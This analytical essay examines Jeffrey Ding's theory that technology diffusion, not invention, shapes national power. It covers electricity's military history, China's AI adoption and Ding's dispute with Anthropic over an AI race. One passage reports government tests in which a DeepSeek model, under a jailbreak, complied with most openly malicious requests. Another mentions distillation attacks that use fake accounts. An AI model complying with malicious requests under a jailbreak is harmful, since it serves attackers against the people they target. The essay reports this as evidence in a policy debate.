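In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe applied the same reasoning to war. They thought research on military innovation paid too much attention to individual weapons, citing a review of 60 cases that did not mention electricity. They call the military effect of a technology like electricity a "general-purpose military transformation". They expect it to be broad and slow, and to work partly through the civilian economy.

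Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, firing guns and running submarines. It had so many military uses that it was hard to guess which would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ten years later, radio and the interception of enemy signals were central to the war at sea.

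Much of electricity's effect on military power was indirect. Electric power made mass production easier, and mass production determined how many weapons a country could field. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year. Electricity was far from the only reason, since a country at war also spends much more on aircraft.

The delays were long and only partly technical. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers did not want to take orders from shore while at sea. Radar became important only in the Second World War, more than 50 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated the physics behind it. Submarines, a narrower technology from the same period, spread much faster. The first modern one entered American service in 1900, and every leading navy had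 a substantial submarine fleet by 1913.

Ding and Dafoe also argued that such a transformation favours countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology. Drezner had suggested the opposite, that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and narrow military gaps, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had raised this as a possibility for AI. Ding and Dafoe replied that owning a few devices is very different from using a technology throughout an armed force. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in combat, during its war with Japan in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of electrification. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe again used submarines as a comparison, to check whether Russia was slow to adopt all military technology.

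Germany is a harder case for Ding and Dafoe because its factories adopted electric power about as quickly as America's, but Britain still won the contest over radio intelligence in the First World War. They described a similar failure in their earlier paper on strategic assets. Germany's early radar was more advanced than Britain's, but the German navy did not share its work with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up to meet them. Industry may give armed forces the opportunity to use a technology well, but it does not ensure that they cooperate.

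### Objections to the theory

In the Asia Policy roundtable, David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, argued that Japan failed to overtake the United States for the simpler reason that it had too few people. He put Japan's population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so Japan would have needed three times America's income per head to match the size of its economy. China, with four times America's population, would need only a quarter of its income per head.

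Ding replied, correctly, that Japan had about half of America's population, and said that Kang had used the wrong measure. Ding prefers one by the political scientist Michael Beckley, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head, because a large population also uses up resources on welfare and domestic security. If China matched America's GDP with a quarter of the GDP per head, it would have a quarter of America's power on this measure.

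Ding was less convincing when he argued that Japan had come closer to America's economy than China has. He wrote that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of America's and its total GDP reached 71%, compared with around 65% for China's total GDP now. But Japan had about half of America's population, so with 85% of the income per head its economy would have been only about 42% as large. The 71% almost certainly uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong, while the 85% seems to adjust for differences in prices. If both comparisons are adjusted for prices, Japan's total GDP was much further behind America's, and China's is already larger than America's. Kang's point about population is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests, though low income per head still counts against China on Beckley's measure.

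Kang also blamed Japan's stagnation on complacency and a failure to carry out economic reforms. Ding did not respond to this, so the roundtable leaves open how much of the stagnation had to do with computers.

Drezner, who teaches at Tufts University, found the history persuasive but argued that the theory can only explain the past if nobody can identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding admitted that perfect forecasts are impossible but pointed to research by Sergio Petralia, who counts how many different classes of patents use the vocabulary of a given technology. This count could identify promising candidates early, but it would not show whether AI or green technology will matter more to growth, which is the kind of choice Drezner had in mind.

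The long delay is a problem for policy too, because politicians have little reason to prepare for a shift in power that is decades away. Ding cited the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act as a long-term investment that politicians had managed to approve. He said governments could also learn from the theory what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he thought his job was to explain how technology changes power, and that policy was the job of policymakers.

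Drezner's complaint that the book is "devoid of politics" is harder to dismiss. Spreading a technology creates winners and losers, and the book does not explain why some governments overcome resistance from the losers. Ding suggested that the benefits of diffusion are spread across many groups, while support for a leading industry helps a smaller group with more reason to lobby for it. He also suggested that countries with decentralised science and technology systems might respond better to new demands for engineering skills. But he offered these as questions for further research, so he has explained why skill infrastructure matters but not yet why only some countries build it.

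Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, asked which institutions work and how anyone could identify them before seeing the results. Ding conceded that he had not specified this. He said the institutions had changed form over time, from night lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but still served to broaden engineering knowledge. This answer is reasonable as history but gives governments little guidance on what to fund now.

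Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might differ from earlier general-purpose technologies because it replaces workers, so that its ability to replicate could drive its spread. Ding did not answer this in his reply, though it may be the most important question for his theory. Earlier technologies needed many trained people to adapt them. If AI systems can do much of that work themselves, a country with few engineers could adopt AI quickly, and access to the best models and enough computing power might matter more than its universities. Leading-sector theory would then fit the world better. But the need for engineers was only part of the reason electricity spread slowly. Factories also had to change their layout, and naval officers had to accept orders by radio.

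## China's diffusion deficit and the dispute over an AI race

In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), an article in the Review of International Political Economy, Ding argued that many estimates of China's strength measure the wrong things, because adopting technology widely matters more than inventing it. Analysts who call China a rising science superpower usually cite patents, scientific papers and research spending, which measure innovation capacity. Ding argued that China's diffusion capacity, its ability to adopt technology widely, was much weaker, and that a country with such a diffusion deficit is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest.

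### How Ding measured the deficit

In the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency ranks countries on dozens of indicators. Ding sorted indicators from the index into two groups, innovation and diffusion, and averaged each country's ranks within each group. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies, and China ranked third in the world on both. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. Ding gave the averages in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), his testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

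| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places behind it in diffusion. Both countries ranked lower in diffusion than in innovation, China by 33 places and the United States by 15.

Some of China's gap probably comes from the indicators themselves. A measure based only on the top three universities or companies favours large countries, which have more to choose from, while a measure of links between businesses and universities covers the whole country, including its poorer provinces. Any large middle-income country with a few excellent institutions would therefore tend to show a deficit on this test, even if it adopted technology as fast as other countries at its income level.

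Ding gave more direct figures on actual adoption in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), his testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He reported that American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of over 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Many businesses get access to AI through cloud computing, which they rent over the internet. China also ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. Ding acknowledged that China had been quick to adopt mobile payments and high-speed rail, but thought these were exceptions.

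To compare the supply of engineers, Ding counted universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. This is an odd way to measure the training of average engineers, because publishing at a leading conference is a sign of research strength. A university could teach thousands of students to apply AI without meeting the standard. The count also doesn't reflect how many students each university trains.

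The figures are also old. The information technology index comes from a 2017 report, but Ding cited it in the present tense in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024). He also wrote that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. By 2023, China had 470 industrial robots per 10,000 factory workers, compared with 295 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

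### The Soviet comparison

Ding cites the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970 as a historical warning. It launched the first satellite, and by 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. American policymakers worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But a study of nine areas of technology ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them across the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry matched the average level of technology in use in the West. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

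The Soviet case shows that a diffusion deficit can mislead outside observers, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen to China. Soviet managers worked to a central plan, with little competition and limited access to foreign technology, while Chinese companies compete fiercely and have spent decades absorbing technology from abroad. Ding himself stressed the importance of this absorption, citing an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated elsewhere.

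### What he told Congress

Ding gave nearly the same advice in both of his 2023 testimonies. In February he told the commission that its latest annual report contained the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. In September he told the senators that their 2022 report on protecting American innovation contained neither "diffusion" nor "adoption".

He first advised them to "keep calm" and avoid exaggerating China's abilities. He also asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it technical advice from 1972 to 1995. Finally, he recommended more funding to spread technology, including support for community colleges that train AI workers and for centres and field services that help small businesses adopt AI.

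The call for calm relied partly on Ding's estimate, which he repeated to the senators, that Chinese language models were years behind. DeepSeek disproved that estimate. The advice on training and small businesses doesn't depend on China's progress, since the United States would benefit from wider adoption of AI in any case.

Ding also told both bodies that his argument had "less bearing" on military power, control of supply chains and prestige, where it might be right to put innovation first. He made his case with fewer qualifications in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), a Foreign Affairs essay adapted from his book. The essay's subtitle said that diffusion matters more than invention in the technology race between the two countries.

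### Whether China is catching up

In August 2025 China announced "AI Plus", a national policy for getting AI into the economy and public services. The policy aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* that the document emphasizes diffusion and adoption. He said it mentions neither chips nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

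This target is not evidence of adoption, and it is hard to interpret because someone who owns a phone with a built-in assistant may count towards it without using AI for anything productive.

Estimates of how many people use AI in China differ. Microsoft estimated that about 16% of working-age people in China used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States, which fits Ding's view. But China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population. Microsoft bases its estimates on use of its own software, adjusted for market share, so it could easily undercount users in China, where people mostly use Chinese apps. The Chinese survey may include people who have only tried a chatbot. Neither figure measures how much businesses use AI, which matters more for Ding's argument.

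The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that deployment matters most but concludes that China "may already be years ahead". It cites AI in Chinese factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Such lists can be misleading, as a piece Ding translated about unused DeepSeek machines showed. But Ding often infers slow adoption of AI from slow adoption of earlier technologies, which can also mislead.

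China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have spread abroad. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they compete well on the world market despite censorship. This does not reduce China's own diffusion deficit, because in Ding's theory an American company that uses a free Chinese model adds to American diffusion. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China to stop making its most powerful models freely downloadable.

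In March 2025, Kuo (2025) asked Ding on the podcast *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* about developments since his book came out, including whether China's enthusiasm for open source was closing the deficit. On CSIS's podcast *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), released the same day, Ding said the United States was still better placed to spread AI because more of its institutions could train engineers. He still held that view in mid-2026, when he wrote that Chinese businesses adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He gave no year for that figure. If it is recent, China has hardly closed the gap since 2018, but if it is the 2018 figure, it cannot show whether the gap is closing.

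### Anthropic's case for urgency

Ding thinks many people in Washington have the wrong kind of race in mind. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he contrasted a "diffusion marathon" with a sprint to AGI that one country wins within a few years. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he said the marathon would last decades and have no obvious finish line.

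Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argued for urgency in *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. It also said that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but it expected the next two years to matter far more than Ding did. It expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build better AI. American models were then at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it acted soon.

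Computing power is central to Anthropic's argument. The company cited an estimate that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It said that Chinese labs stayed close to American ones by smuggling in American chips, using American chips in overseas data centres, and making "distillation attacks", in which they use thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic wanted the US government to close these routes by tightening export controls and acting against distillation, and to promote American AI abroad.

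The company gave military reasons for hurrying. It argued that once a model could find software vulnerabilities or coordinate drones, a government could put it into use "in weeks, not years". It also worried that China could come out ahead if it had models nearly as good as America's and spread them faster through its economy and security services.

Anthropic thought a narrow lead would also make AI less safe, because companies would release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate. It cited American government tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

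### Ding's reply

Ding replied about two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, comparing the company's certainty to religious dogma. He mocked its timeline, noting that in January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. This point is weaker than it looks because both dates could be right. Anthropic's paper describes the world it expects in 2028, after transformative AI has arrived.

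Ding's main objection was that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. He wrote that his book documented long delays in the spread of more than ten such technologies, and that electricity took decades to change armed forces. The "weeks, not years" claim relied on a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, where he thought people had exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

He also doubted that China would be better at adopting AI for military use. His forthcoming article in Security Studies compares how well China and the United States integrate civilian and military work. It finds that China lags significantly in sharing technologies, facilities and personnel between the two sectors, although American officials often describe this as a Chinese strength. Anthropic's paper mostly cites Chinese plans and purchases, which do not show that China's armed forces use AI well.

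Ding thought Anthropic offered a false choice between American leadership and authoritarian AI. A strong Chinese AI industry would not necessarily spread repression abroad, just as the internet did not make China democratic. The two countries' AI industries are also connected. Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Ding warned that export controls could speed up China's efforts to make advanced chips and build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. These risks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to affect national power. He said tighter controls could also make it harder to cooperate on safety, but acknowledged that they might still be worthwhile. He had argued earlier on the CSIS podcast that the United States should concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China.

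This case against controls is incomplete, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it. If adoption decides which country benefits most, a chip shortage that slows Chinese adoption is a reason to keep the controls. Ding needs to show that China would replace American chips quickly enough to cancel out that advantage, and Anthropic saw little evidence that it would.

Ding was fair to question whether a bigger American lead would make AI safer, and he cited a theoretical model in which more competitors sometimes reduce the danger. But he did not address the test results for DeepSeek. He acknowledged "some validity" in the worry that the Chinese government would get early access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's powerful tool for finding software flaws.

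That concession matters because cyberattacks do not require AI to be widely diffused. Anthropic reported that with Mythos, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A small team with a similar model could look for flaws to exploit, even if most of the country's factories had never used AI. Ding had told Congress that his argument applied less to military power, and his reply to Anthropic would have been stronger if it had kept to that limit.

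### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity did

Ding gave one sentence to the possibility that AI could improve itself and so spread faster than earlier technologies. He then described an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. Ding argued that making such changes across an economy would take a long time. But this small team reorganised its work far faster than factories did when they adopted electricity, which took decades.

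Evidence published since then has made the possibility harder to dismiss. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

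Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science test. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 750 times less.

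METR's estimate is a serious problem for Ding's timetable but does not refute his theory. It measures how fast models improve, and a hospital or factory may still take years to change how it works. If models improve faster than organisations can adapt, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for could grow. But AI may also do much of the adapting itself, which would make a shortage of engineers less important.

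Falling prices can likewise speed adoption only so much, since cost was only part of what delayed electrification. But AI is easier to start using because it runs on computers and internet connections that most businesses already have. Cheap AI could also help China more than the United States, since China's smaller firms have less money and, according to Ding, fewer engineers. Ding therefore has good reason to expect AI to spread unevenly, but his historical cases are much weaker evidence that it will take decades.

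### Influence in Washington

Ding told the South China Morning Post that diffusion was a neglected subject when he began his book, but it no longer is. Congressional bodies have invited him to testify, RAND published his proposal for a national diffusion strategy, and Good Authority (2025) reported that his book had attracted attention from leading AI companies. This shows that influential people have heard his argument, but not that it changed any policy.

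Others make similar arguments without clearly drawing on Ding's work. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank that had published Allen's report, also urged the United States to behave like a marathon runner. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* lists several more people who question the race to build the best model, including the retired general Jack Shanahan and Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen describes a paper co-written with Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School on China's "diffusion-forward" strategy. Shared language is weak evidence that Ding influenced these arguments, especially since many people were watching China promote AI adoption.

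China's own policy almost certainly did not come from Ding's work. Its "Internet Plus" policy, an earlier attempt to spread digital technology through the economy, was already in place in 2016, before Ding had published any work on diffusion.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan comes closer to Ding's view than earlier American policy did, because it identifies slow adoption as the main bottleneck. Ding still thought the administration had hurt America's ability to spread AI far more than it had helped. He compared the plan to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out".

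Washington took the opposite approach on chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers decided to use chips to slow China down, and names Eric Schmidt, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND among those who seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. RAND has also given Ding a platform for his alternative, but the export controls have outlasted the administration that introduced them.
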